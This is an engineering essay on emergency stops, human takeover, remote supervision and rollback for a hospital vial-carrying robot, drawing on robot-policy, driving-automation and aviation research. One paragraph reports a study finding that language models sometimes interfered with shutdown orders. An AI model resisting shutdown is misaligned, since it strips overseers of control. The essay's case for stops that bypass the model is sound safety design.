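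Lu and colleagues measured computing times for π0.5, a later model, at 30 actions a second. The reaction time ranges from 80 to 180 ms on the powerful card and from about 300 to 640 ms on a cheaper one, so the same policy could let the vial robot travel almost a metre before reacting. Their own method releases the first actions before the whole block is ready, which cuts the average reaction time on the cheaper card from 470 to 372 ms. *πR²* (2026) objects that this method still bases a whole block on one observation. Its alternative updates the reading of the robot's own position at every control step, but it updates the images and the instruction more slowly, so the robot would still be slow to respond to a written "stop".

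Other methods cut a block short. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) lists several that use signals such as the model's uncertainty to decide how many actions to execute. *AutoIntervene* (2026) compares the next block with the camera images and selects who should have control. These methods respond to signs that the policy is unreliable, so they could miss a problem that only the supervisor has noticed.

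### Why the stop must bypass the model

A controller below the model can avoid the delay from action blocks by discarding the queued actions within one control step. But this doesn't help if the model can then refill the queue.

*DeRail* (2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm. The researchers trained a policy on 100 short recordings that paired the instruction "remain still" with a motionless arm. They then gave that instruction at five moments partway through each of ten tasks and discarded the remaining actions. The arm moved more than 10 cm in all 50 runs, and it travelled 41 cm on average over the 100 control steps after the instruction.

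In another test, the policy received the same instruction as the gripper approached a bowl. It picked up the bowl in all 20 runs, and in 17 of 20 when the researchers hid everything in the images except the robot and the bowl. They conclude that the sight of a gripper near an object strongly influences the policy, whatever the instruction. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, found a related problem at the start of a task. All six versions of the policies they tested began to move in every episode even when the instruction was empty, and training one to hold still did not reliably prevent it from moving.

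*DeRail*'s stop test covered one policy in simulation, and more training might well improve the result. The best evidence that a stop command can work through a model comes from *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which ran two models side by side on a real humanoid. One controlled the robot while the other listened and could interrupt the first. All 30 spoken emergency stops worked.

That is a useful way to interrupt a robot in conversation, but it isn't enough for an emergency stop. Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. Liu and colleagues also don't report how long the stops took. Their robot's spoken replies took 2.26 s on average. If a stop took as long, the vial robot would travel 3.4 m before stopping.

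More trials could narrow these uncertainties, but a stop that depends on the model's understanding is least likely to work when the model has misunderstood the scene, which is often why people press the button. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown order in tests. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* attributes much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions. Engineers can build a sound stop without settling the cause, because removing a drive's torque doesn't depend on the model.

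The model can help during a stop because it may have information the safe controller lacks, such as which vial is leaking. It can receive the stop command at the same moment as the safe controller and suggest where to put the tray. The safe controller can use the suggestion if it arrives in time and fits the exit plan, and otherwise ignore it. A redirection can go through the model, since a person can still stop the robot if the redirection fails. Redirections will fail fairly often for now. *DeRail*'s method for changing tasks partway through raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6% in one set of simulated tests, so almost half of the changes still failed.

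A stop that bypasses the model must also run on something the model can't slow down or crash. Nesti and colleagues put both controllers on one chip but separated them with a hypervisor, software that keeps several operating systems apart. The neural network ran under Linux on one side, while the sensors, actuators, monitor and safe controller belonged to the other. NVIDIA describes a stronger separation in its IGX Thor computer for robots, where a "safety island" has its own power, clocks and connections. This is the maker's description of a component, and a robot builder could still undo the separation by sending the stop signal through the main processor. With either kind of separation, the vial robot's red button should stay wired to the drives.

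### Authentication

Anyone who can imitate the supervisor's console can drive the robot. An attacker could also record "run" messages and replay them after the supervisor has pressed stop, which would keep resetting the watchdog. The robot has to verify that each message is new and comes from the right console. A cryptographic code in the message lets it do this, usually in far less than a millisecond.

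Most of the delay comes from the procedures around the code, such as logging in. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 15 m while a supervisor spends ten seconds typing a password. An expired certificate or a wrong clock can block the stop entirely. The supervisor should log in before the robot moves, and the system should renew its keys well before the old ones expire.

The red button on the chassis can accept a stop from anyone, because an attacker has to be standing next to the robot to press it, and a false stop usually does less harm than a false movement. Stop commands sent over a network need authentication, because without it one attacker could halt every robot in a hospital, including some in front of fire doors or carrying a patient's samples. Authentication can't prevent every such attack, since someone near the robot can jam the radio and trigger the watchdog, but it does keep out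 remote attackers.

The watchdog also limits the harm when authentication blocks a genuine stop. Once the supervisor presses the button, the console sends no more "run" messages. If the robot rejects the "stop" messages, it receives nothing valid and brakes after 0.3 s anyway. For this to work, a rejected message must not reset the watchdog timer. Rejected messages shouldn't trigger a stop either, or an attacker could halt the robot by sending invalid ones.

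### Rules for stopping, taking over and restarting

The rules should be much stricter for starting motion than for stopping it, because a mistaken restart can move the robot into someone picking up glass, while a mistaken stop usually just causes a delay.

| | Stop | Takeover | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may command it | Anyone at the chassis; any supervisor who is logged in | One trained person who is logged in | Someone authorised who has checked the robot and the aisle |
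| Actions needed | One | Request control, then hold the enabling device | Reset, then a separate start command |
| Two people disagree | The robot stops | The person in control keeps it until they release it | The robot stays stopped |
| A message is missing or invalid | The watchdog stops the robot | The watchdog stops the robot | The robot stays stopped |

Any single stop command is enough to stop the machine, but it can restart only when every restart condition holds at once. A stop also can't depend on holding a lease like Spot's, because a second supervisor who saw the danger first would have to obtain the lease before pressing the button.

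These rules differ from those of Simplex in how the learned controller regains control. Jäger and colleagues' monitor returns control to it automatically once the robot is back near its path. That is reasonable when the monitor made the switch, because it can measure whether the error has gone. When a person made the switch, the monitor has no information about why, so the robot must wait for a person to release it. Before the robot moves again, the controller must also discard any actions left in the current block and have the policy compute a new block from fresh images. Otherwise the arm could reach for a vial that a technician has already taken away.

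A takeover doesn't cancel a stop. If a pedestrian has pressed the red button, the supervisor can't drive the robot away with the joystick until someone at the robot has reset the button.

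## Handing control to a person

A takeover requires more from the supervisor than a stop, which the machine completes by itself once the supervisor presses the button. After the first push of the joystick, the supervisor has to keep doing the work that the planner was doing. A successful takeover therefore depends on the supervisor noticing the request, understanding the situation, choosing an action and then controlling the machine well.

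Suppose the vial robot can't find a way past a trolley and signals the supervisor to steer. The supervisor looks up after 2 s, takes 5 s to see that the tray is full and that someone is crouching behind the trolley, and needs another second to grip the enabling device and push the joystick (illustrative figures). In those 8 s the robot would travel 12 m at 1.5 m/s, so it should stop before it signals. A car on a motorway can't safely stop, so it has to keep driving until the driver is ready. Most of the research on takeover time concerns such cars.

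### First input and stable control

Researchers use different endpoints when measuring takeover time. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* measures it up to the moment the driver presses a "takeover" button. This endpoint is clear, but a driver can press the button before understanding what is happening on the road.

*The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process* measured how quickly drivers put their hands on the wheel and how long they needed to return the car to a safe position. The car had drifted 1.5 m off its line when it signalled the driver to take over. Drivers with no other activity reached the wheel in about 1.3 s on average but needed about 4.2 s to return the car to a safe position. Drivers busy with another activity took 1.9 to 2.6 s to reach the wheel and at least half a second longer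 than the first group to return the car to safety. The greatest drift was about 2.8 m in both groups, so distraction mainly lengthened the time the car spent out of position.

A driver's reaction time and the time they then need to control the situation can also depend on different factors. In a simulator experiment with 30 participants and 18 traffic situations, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found a mean reaction time of 3.12 s, with a standard deviation of 0.62 s. Visibility, the gap to the car in front and that car's acceleration had no significant effect on reaction time, but the gap and the acceleration did affect how long drivers needed to control the situation afterwards. Measuring only reaction time would therefore have shown little difference between the easy and the difficult situations.

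A specification for the vial robot should therefore limit both the time to the first joystick input and the time until control is stable. It could define stable control as, for example, the robot having stayed within 10 cm of the intended path for 3 s without touching anything. Without such a definition, each tester will judge stability by eye.

### How long drivers take

The largest body of evidence is a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covers 129 studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, reports that mean takeover times in the meta-analysis ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s across 520 cases and averaged 2.72 s. The review also calculated an average of 1.14 s from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose separate means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s. Manufacturers often collect such data from trained test drivers who,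 unlike an owner who has been watching a film, are already watching the road. This would help to explain the lower average.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s, with a long tail of slow responses. At 130 km/h, a car covers 69 m in the shorter time and 928 m in the longer one. Because an average can hide such slow responses, Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should report the full distribution. Some of the slow drivers may have seen no need to hurry, so the longest times don't show how those drivers would respond to an alarm.

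Drivers generally take over faster when they have less warning. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reports from earlier meta-analyses that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 s to the takeover time, although the effect may vanish when the warning is short. At that rate, giving a driver 10 s of warning instead of 5 s would delay the takeover by 1 to 1.5 s but still leave 3.5 to 4 s more to deal with the problem. A longer warning therefore helps whenever the machine can detect the problem early enough.

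Visual tasks lengthen the takeover, while listening tasks have little effect. A handheld device delays the takeover more than one fixed to the dashboard, because the driver has to put it down first. Studies have found conflicting effects of age. Drivers also differ in ways that can't be seen from the outside. In *Highly automated driving*, which tested drivers' mental abilities, working memory was the best predictor of who avoided a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Surprisingly, drivers who were better at suppressing automatic responses were more likely to crash.

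None of these figures applies directly to someone watching a robot on a screen, who can't feel a seat shake or hear the tray rattle and may be looking at another robot. An engineer can use the driving studies to plan a trial, but should set the time limit by testing the robot's own supervisors without warning during ordinary shifts.

### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies, second by second, how automated lane keeping systems must hand control to the driver. These systems drive a car in its lane for long periods on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. A "transition demand" is the system's request for the driver to take over.

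| Time from the request | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual warning, plus a sound or vibration; turns off films and other entertainment on the car's screens; keeps driving |
| By 4 s | Makes the warning stronger and adds a vibration or a tug that the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, starts the minimal risk manoeuvre with the hazard lights on |
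| Standstill | Switches itself off; the car stays put until someone moves it by hand |

The system should brake at no more than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre, except very briefly or after a severe failure. At 130 km/h, a vehicle travels 361 m in 10 s, and braking to a stop at that rate takes another 163 m. If the system has advance information about an obstacle, such as the end of the permitted stretch of road, it must request a takeover early enough to stop before it, which at 130 km/h means at least 524 m ahead. If the problem is unexpected, the system must request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

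The car may stop waiting for the driver and begin the manoeuvre after 10 s at the earliest. This is often described as the time the driver has, but the driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. Ten seconds is comfortably longer than the average takeover times in the research but shorter than the slowest ones, which is tolerable only because the car can stop without help.

The car must also check that the driver is available before it needs to hand over control. It must consider the driver unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 s. Once it considers the driver unavailable, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 s it makes a transition demand. If a driver falls asleep just after showing both signs, and the manufacturer uses the longest intervals allowed, 55 s can pass before the car starts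 to stop. At 130 km/h, the car travels 2 km under automatic control in that time.

### What counts as an override

To override the system by steering, the driver must exceed a threshold of force and duration, which the manufacturer sets to prevent accidental overrides, such as when a knee bumps the wheel. The threshold must depend partly on whether the driver is paying attention. The driver can also override the system's control of the speed by braking harder than it does, but this switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Otherwise, the car asks the driver to take over. This rule prevents a driver who stamps on the brake from leaving the car with nobody steering.

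During a transition demand, the system also switches off if the driver takes hold of the wheel and is either looking at the road or mirrors or has their head turned towards the driving task. These checks are a sensible measure of readiness to drive, but a driver may pass them without knowing why the system issued the demand.

The regulation limits the driver's authority in one respect, by letting the system weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This would help if a startled driver wrenched the wheel towards a lorry. But if a driver swerved towards a barrier to avoid a child the sensors had missed, it would do harm if the system blocked the swerve. The vial robot shouldn't weaken or ignore stop commands in this way, but it could reasonably block joystick input that would drive it into a wall.

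### The wider UN regulation of 2026

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules for automated driving in general, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. An AFP report on CTV News describes two votes. Countries in a 1958 agreement adopted the rules as a regulation under which they recognise each other's approvals. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

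The first version, UN Regulation 185, relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary from a vehicle-security company, says the rules separate systems that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. A system that needs one must check that this person is ready before handing over control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds.

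That approach suits vehicles as different as a taxi and a lorry better than a single ten-second rule would. It also makes the manufacturer's evidence about takeover more important, and harder for an outsider to check. The text will change again, since GlobalAutoRegs lists plans for at least two rounds of amendments. The Council of the EU also listed Regulation 157 for possible modification at the June session, so a manufacturer needs the current edition of both.

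### What the 737 MAX assumed of its pilots

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Each activation could move the tail up to 2.5 degrees in just over 9 s. If the pilot corrected it, MCAS could start again 5 s later.

Boeing's safety assessment relied on the crew to recognise the movement and counter it. The US House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed a response within 4 s, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 s in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. A pilot who reacts after 4 s stops the tail after it has moved about 1 degree, but by 10 s it has completed its movement.

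The US National Transportation Safety Board also found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of the assumption reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor fault that would cause it. In the real flights, that fault also made the control column shake and the speed and height readings disagree. The crews had to find the cause among several alarms, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the crews' manuals.

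The Lion Air crash shows how dangerous it can be to pass control from one person to another. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and kept the aircraft flying. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea about a minute later. The day before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also switched off the trim, which was the prescribed first step, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand, and they didn't regain control.

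Boeing's mistake was to treat an assumed pilot reaction time as a safeguard without testing it on ordinary crews facing the whole fault. Designers have to assume something about how people will react, and Boeing could point out that pilots train for runaway trim and that regulators had accepted the reaction time for planning. The redesigned MCAS relies less on the pilots. It compares two sensors, activates only once per event, and can't move the tail further than the pilot can counter with the column.

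In the equivalent test for the vial robot, the supervisor would face a failed wheel sensor, a map in the wrong place and three alarms at once, without knowing which fault was coming. If some supervisors fail, the engineer should change what the robot does by itself before adding extra training.

### Remote supervisors: advice or driving

When a supervisor steers a robot over a network, both the video and the commands are delayed, by 0.2 s each in the earlier illustration. Suppose the supervisor turns the robot at 30 degrees a second and releases the joystick when the video shows it pointing the right way. By then the robot has already turned 6 degrees too far, and it turns another 6 before the release takes effect. After driving 3 m, it is about 0.6 m to one side of where the supervisor meant it to go. The supervisor naturally corrects in the other direction, usually by too much, and the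 robot begins to weave. The simplest fix is to drive more slowly. At a tenth of the turning rate, the error would be about 1 degree.

Delay does much less harm if the supervisor gives advice while the robot drives. The robot might ask, "May I pass the trolley on the left?" An answer that takes 10 s is still useful if the trolley hasn't moved, because the robot's own scanner keeps checking for people. Waymo, the US robotaxi company, describes its remote help this way. A car can ask a human agent a question, but the car's own software stays in control and doesn't rely only on the answer.

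A supervisor's advice can still be wrong, often because they joined late. For example, they may see a robot standing in front of a trolley without knowing that a technician walked behind it eight seconds earlier. Before showing any movement controls, the robot should send a short replay, report why it stopped and show what it is carrying. All advice should also expire, so that the robot doesn't act on old permission to pass on the left after someone has opened a cupboard there.

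A person still has to drive when the robot can't understand the scene at all. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) reports that operators navigating disaster-response courses did better when they could switch between steering and letting the robot drive than when they could only steer. In a simulated arena, performance improved further when software could also start a switch, and the operators found the work easier. On a real robot, the same arrangement led to conflicts between the operator and the software over control.

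The vial robot avoids that conflict because it must wait for a person to release control before it drives itself again. This loses some of the gain that Chiou and colleagues measured in simulation, but in an aisle with people in it, knowing who is steering matters more than a faster delivery. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a supervisor who steers by joystick probably counts as a driver, which also gives the maker a reason to prefer advice.

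Training matters too. Chiou and colleagues recall that workers at the Fukushima nuclear plant operated robots for hours in protective suits after only brief lessons. The robots had some autonomous functions, but the operators steered by hand throughout because nobody trusted them. Staff who first encounter a takeover mode in an emergency are likely to distrust it too, and so not use it.

### How many supervisors a fleet needs

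A remote supervisor usually serves many machines, so a request may have to wait before anyone notices it. Suppose 100 vehicles each request help once an hour, and each request takes 2 minutes to handle. That is 200 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 3.3 operators busy all the time.

Four operators would seem to be enough, but requests arrive unevenly. The Erlang C formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a request has to wait:

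P = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + B), where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

*a* is the load (3.33) and *c* is the number of operators. With six operators, *B* is 4.29 and the other terms add up to 24.64, so *P* is 4.29/28.93, or about 15%. Requests that have to wait reach an operator after *s*/(*c* − *a*) on average, where *s* is the length of a request.

| Operators | Requests that wait | Average wait of those | All requests waiting over a minute |
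|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 180 s | 47% |
| 5 | 33% | 72 s | 14% |
| 6 | 15% | 45 s | 4% |
| 8 | 2% | 26 s | 0.2% |

Six operators seem a sensible choice, and each would be busy just over half the time. Cutting the team to four because they seem idle would leave almost half the requests waiting more than a minute. A stop command must bypass this queue.

The formula assumes that vehicles need help independently of one another, but a power cut, a software fault or a snowstorm makes them all need it at once. Suppose each vehicle now needs help after every 6 minutes of driving instead of every 60. Six operators finish three requests a minute, which keeps only 18 vehicles moving. Of the other 82, 6 are receiving help and 76 are waiting about 25 minutes each.

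Serving that surge without a queue would take more than 25 operators, and few companies will pay for 19 people to sit idle on all other days. Shortening the requests helps more, because six operators can just about keep up if they only have to confirm something and each request takes 20 s. The fleet can also send fewer requests, or a dispatcher can take vehicles off the road before the queue grows. For vial robots, a fire alarm that closes every door in the hospital might cause the surge. Robots that haven't yet set off should then stay at their benches, and operators should first answer requests from those blocking a corridor.

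### San Francisco, December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to a large part of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes across the affected area, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained three days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a human to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage caused a sharp rise in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo then had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

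Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, and it leaves out anything the company preferred not to discuss. It is still more informative than the videos of stationary cars, because it identifies the queue as a cause. The arithmetic above shows how easily a queue could have formed. If one crossing in ten had led to a request, and each request had taken 2 minutes, the requests alone would have needed 23 hours of operators' time, most of it within one evening.

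Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would give the cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively. This prevents the requests, which no realistic number of extra operators would have done. It also removes a human check from some crossings when pedestrians and other drivers are least predictable. Waymo would need to show that the cars handle dark junctions as safely without the confirmation as with it. The 7,000 crossings don't show this, because a person helped with an unknown number of them.

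A power failure can also disable the mobile network that carries the cars' requests for help, so they can't reach an operator even if one is free. The industry has known since the North Beach stoppage of 2023 that several cars can stop at once. A fleet that normally relies on human help when its cars run into difficulty needs a fallback for the hours when nobody answers, and its maker has to test that fallback with the operators' room disconnected.

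## Designing rollback for actions and for software

Stopping a machine or taking control of it often leaves the task half finished. The vial robot may have one vial in its gripper, three in an analyser and eight still on the tray. Before work resumes, the robot or a person has to bring all twelve to a sound state. Database engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. Their methods are a good place to start, although several of the assumptions behind them don't hold for a robot.

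### How databases undo work

A database groups related changes into a transaction, which must take effect completely or not at all. Suppose the laboratory's sample database moves a vial's record from the tray to the analyser by deleting one entry and adding another. If the power failed between the two changes, the vial would appear in neither place. To prevent this, the database writes the old and new values to a log before it makes each change. After a restart, it repeats the changes of finished transactions and restores the old values for unfinished ones. It also saves checkpoints at intervals, so that it doesn't have to process the whole log after a restart. Frequent checkpoints make recovery faster but slow down normal work.

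This suits transactions that last a fraction of a second. An hour-long transaction would have to lock everyone else out of its records for the whole hour. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Each step takes effect immediately and has a compensating transaction that offsets it. If step 4 fails, the system compensates for steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order. It can also retry the failed step from the last saved point and continue.

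Compensation doesn't restore the earlier state exactly. Cancelling a hotel booking frees the room, but the hotel may keep a fee and may already have turned another guest away. A robot's task resembles a saga more than an ordinary transaction because it is also a long series of steps whose effects other people see immediately.

### Which assumptions fail for physical actions

| A database can usually assume that | With the vial robot |
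|---|---|
| Every change goes through the log | A technician moves a vial by hand |
| Restoring the old value restores the old state | A sample put back on the tray has still warmed up |
| Undoing a change endangers nobody | The arm has to move again, next to people |
| The system can retry a failed compensation | A second grip may crack the glass |
| The system can wait while it recovers | The robot is blocking the aisle |
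| The repair doesn't depend on the part that failed | The arm that dropped one vial has to pick up the next |

An incomplete log causes the most trouble. Unlike a completed database write, a completed robot command may not have had the intended result. After the command "place vial 7 in slot 3", the vial may be in slot 4 or on the floor. The log therefore has to record both the command and what the robot observed afterwards, with the time and sensor for each observation.

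Rolling back a physical action is a task with its own risks. Like any other movement, it needs a clear path, enough battery and working parts.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if the robot can restore the earlier state with no difference that matters. It is compensable if something remains changed but a further action can offset it. It is irreversible if no later action can make up for what was lost.

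| Action | Class | What can follow | What can change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the tray to the wrong bench | Reversible | Carry it back | The samples get too warm |
| Putting a vial in the wrong analyser slot | Compensable | Move the vial and correct the record | A doctor acts on the wrong result |
| Spilling a vial | Irreversible | Clean up and report the loss | A fresh sample can replace the lost one |

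The spill is irreversible for that sample, but the laboratory can sometimes compensate by drawing a new one. This works for a routine blood test, but not for a biopsy or for blood taken before a patient received a drug. The robot usually can't tell from looking at the vial whether the sample can be replaced, so the engineer should treat every loss as permanent unless the sample's record shows that a replacement is available.

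The class can also change with time. If the robot detects the misplaced vial before the analyser takes any liquid, moving it to the right slot almost reverses the mistake. After the measurement, the laboratory also has to withdraw a result filed under the wrong patient's name. If a doctor has already prescribed a drug based on that result, withdrawing the result doesn't undo any dose the patient has taken. Suppose the analyser starts 90 s after the vial arrives and a supervisor takes two minutes to answer the robot's question. By then, moving the vial is no longer enough. The robot should therefore send the analyser a hold request before asking the supervisor what to do.

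### Checks before the point of no return

A task is easier to roll back if its irreversible step comes as late as possible. Software engineers who use sagas sometimes call this step the pivot. Every step before the pivot needs a working compensation, and every step after it should be repeatable until it succeeds. When the vial robot adds a reagent to a sample, it should fetch the bottle, read both barcodes and weigh the vial before it pours. Afterwards it only has to record the volume and put the bottle back, and it can safely retry either step.

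The point of no return comes before the visible effect because the arm needs time to stop. Suppose the robot pours from a container the same size as the vials described earlier, 20 mm wide inside and filled to 5 mm below the rim. Ignoring sloshing, the liquid reaches the rim when the container tilts by about 27 degrees, since tan 27° is roughly 5/10. If the arm tilts it at 30 degrees a second, responds to a stop command after 0.2 s and then takes 0.1 s to come to rest (illustrative figures), it turns another 7.5 degrees after the command. A stop command given beyond about 19 degrees is therefore too late, so all checks have to finish before the container reaches that angle. A slower tilt would leave more time for them.

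A person can be one of these checks. Qin and colleagues describe five levels of human authority, which an engineer could match to the classes of action. For reversible actions, a person may only need to be able to interrupt the robot at any time or review its log later. For compensable actions, the robot can ask for approval only when something looks wrong. An irreversible action may need approval every time. The fifth level lets a person take direct control.

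If a supervisor has to approve every placement, a robot that delivers twelve vials ten times a day will generate 120 nearly identical requests, and the supervisor will probably stop reading them. It is better to reserve approval for cases the robot's own checks can't settle, such as an irreplaceable sample or a label it can't read. The request should show the label, the weight and the destination so that the supervisor can check them. The approval should lapse after a few seconds or as soon as the vial moves, because it applies only to the situation the supervisor saw.

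### Declaring a rollback for each skill

Qin and colleagues put a control layer between the planning software and the motors, and give each skill a declaration that this layer can read. The declaration lists the skill's name and inputs, the conditions that must hold before it starts and those that should hold when it ends, the permissions it needs, its risk, how to roll it back, and the environments in which the robot may use it.

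The paper's example is a skill for grasping an object. Its entry lists two preconditions (the object is visible and the arm is ready), a medium risk level, and a rollback, which is to release the object and retract the arm. That rollback is sensible while the object is on the table, but if the arm is holding a glass vial a metre above the floor, releasing it would cause the damage that the rollback should prevent. The right rollback depends on how far the skill has progressed, so one entry per skill isn't enough.

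Here is an example declaration for the skill of moving one vial from the tray to the analyser, with a separate rollback for each phase.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Vial number and analyser slot |
| Before starting | Label matches the vial number; camera saw the slot empty within the last 2 s; analyser is paused |
| After finishing | Label read in the right slot; vial upright; gripper empty |
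| Permission | Handling samples |
| Risk | Medium; high for an irreplaceable sample |
| Rollback before lifting | Open the gripper and withdraw the arm |
| Rollback while carrying | Return the vial to its place on the tray, if the place is still empty |
| Rollback after release | Pick the vial up again, if the analyser is still paused |
| Rollback after the analyser takes liquid | None; flag the result and call a technician |
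| Retries | One |
| Environment | Half speed near people; approval needed for an irreplaceable sample |

The control layer uses the declaration both before and during a skill's execution. Before the skill starts, the layer checks whether the robot may use it in the current setting, then checks the particular request against the current rules. It can refuse the request, refer it to a person, or change it, for instance by lowering the speed because people are nearby. While the skill is running, the layer compares the sensor readings with what the declaration and the rules allow. If they disagree, it continues, pauses, stops, rolls back or hands over to a person, depending on the kind of failure, the risk, the environment, who has authority, and whether a rollback exists. A failed grasp in a simulator may justify an automatic retry, while the same failure with a fragile object on a real robot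 may call for an immediate pause and a person's confirmation.

If the analyser restarts by itself while the arm is carrying a vial towards it, the layer can roll back by returning the vial to the tray, because the vial is intact and its place is still empty. If the arm has already let go of the vial and the analyser is about to take liquid, the layer should stop the analyser and hand over control.

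The main advantage of this arrangement is that engineers can inspect and change the declarations without retraining the model that plans the task. But the layer will enforce a mistaken declaration as strictly as a correct one, so someone must test each rollback on the real machine, in every phase, before declaring that it works. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, even skills that supported rollback sometimes failed to complete it. The design also needs a task that divides into separate skills. A learned policy that turns camera images directly into continuous movement has no such divisions, so the layer could only limit its speed, force and working area.

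The layer can crash too, and the design then halts all actions by default. Its designers acknowledge that halting could itself cause a failure when time is short, so the vial robot's exit plan would have to work without the layer.

### The rollback procedure

Suppose a technician presses the emergency stop while the arm is carrying vial 7 to the analyser. Vials 1 to 3 are already in their slots. The rollback could then proceed as follows.

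1. Stop. The robot follows the exit plan for this phase and discards its queued movements. It also saves its log before anything restarts, because the last entries may show what went wrong.
2. Observe again. The robot takes new pictures, reads the labels it can see and weighs the tray. A technician checks the floor and the aisle. The robot records anything it can't see as unknown, even if nothing seems to have changed.
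3. Compare with the checkpoint. The last checkpoint shows twelve vials on the tray, and the log accounts for the four that the robot has moved. If vial 9 is also missing, someone took it or it fell, and the robot shouldn't move until a person has found it.
4. Choose. The robot reverses an action if the action is reversible, the way back is clear and the cause of the failure is known. It compensates if the declaration gives a tested compensation. It hands over to a person if the action is irreversible, the cause is unknown, or the rollback would need the part that failed.
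5. Verify. The robot carries out one action at a time and checks the result of each before starting the next. Where possible, it uses a different sensor from the one that may have caused the error.
6. Resume. The robot records a new checkpoint and plans the rest of the task from what it has just observed. It moves on only after a person has reset the stop and given a separate start command. If steps 4 and 5 required movement, the person has to authorise that movement first in the same way.

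The robot doesn't have to return to the checkpoint. Vials 1 to 3 are where they belong, so taking them out again would risk dropping one for no benefit. If vial 7 is intact and the technician stopped the robot because of a trolley, the quickest recovery may be to finish placing it. Rolling back is worthwhile when the earlier state is safer than the present one or when later steps depend on a mistake.

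### Correcting a wrong belief before undoing anything

Step 2 is easy to skip, since the robot already has a record of where everything is. *AquaMend* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) deals with cases where that record is wrong. In one example, a robot measures the water in several cups and pours into the one it has recorded as least full. If someone secretly adds water to that cup, the robot pours into the wrong one even though it carries out every movement correctly. Repeating the movement would repeat the mistake, and undoing it would still leave a false record that could cause another error.

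An undo based on a false record can make things worse. If a technician has put another vial in the tray slot that the robot has recorded as empty, returning vial 7 to that slot will push the two glass vials against each other.

AquaMend links three kinds of item in a graph: measurements, the beliefs they support, and the actions that relied on those beliefs. A belief here is a stored statement such as "cup 3 is the least full". When a monitor reports that a belief may be wrong, the method compares the expected costs of three responses:

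- keep the belief and carry on: *qL*
- undo the actions that relied on it: *B*
- measure again, then act on the result: *r* + *q* × min(*B*, *L*)

*q* is the probability that the belief is wrong in a way that matters for the task, and *L* is the loss if it is wrong and nobody corrects it. *B* is the loss from undoing the actions, and *r* is the loss from taking the new measurement. The last term uses the smaller of *B* and *L* because, after measuring, the robot can still either undo the actions or, if acceptable, leave the error alone.

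Suppose the vial robot has put three vials in a rack and then receives a warning that it may be the wrong rack. Reading the rack's label again takes 4 s, and moving the vials back takes 60 s. Leaving them in the wrong rack would cost the staff 600 s, and the probability that the warning is right is 30% (all illustrative). Carrying on costs 0.3 × 600 = 180 s on average, and moving the vials immediately costs 60 s. Reading the label first costs 4 + 0.3 × 60 = 22 s. Where undoing costs less than the uncorrected loss, measuring first beats undoing immediately if

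r < (1 − q)B

In the example, the robot should read the label first unless the probability of an error is above about 93%. Reading first helps when the alarm is false, because the robot then doesn't move any vials.

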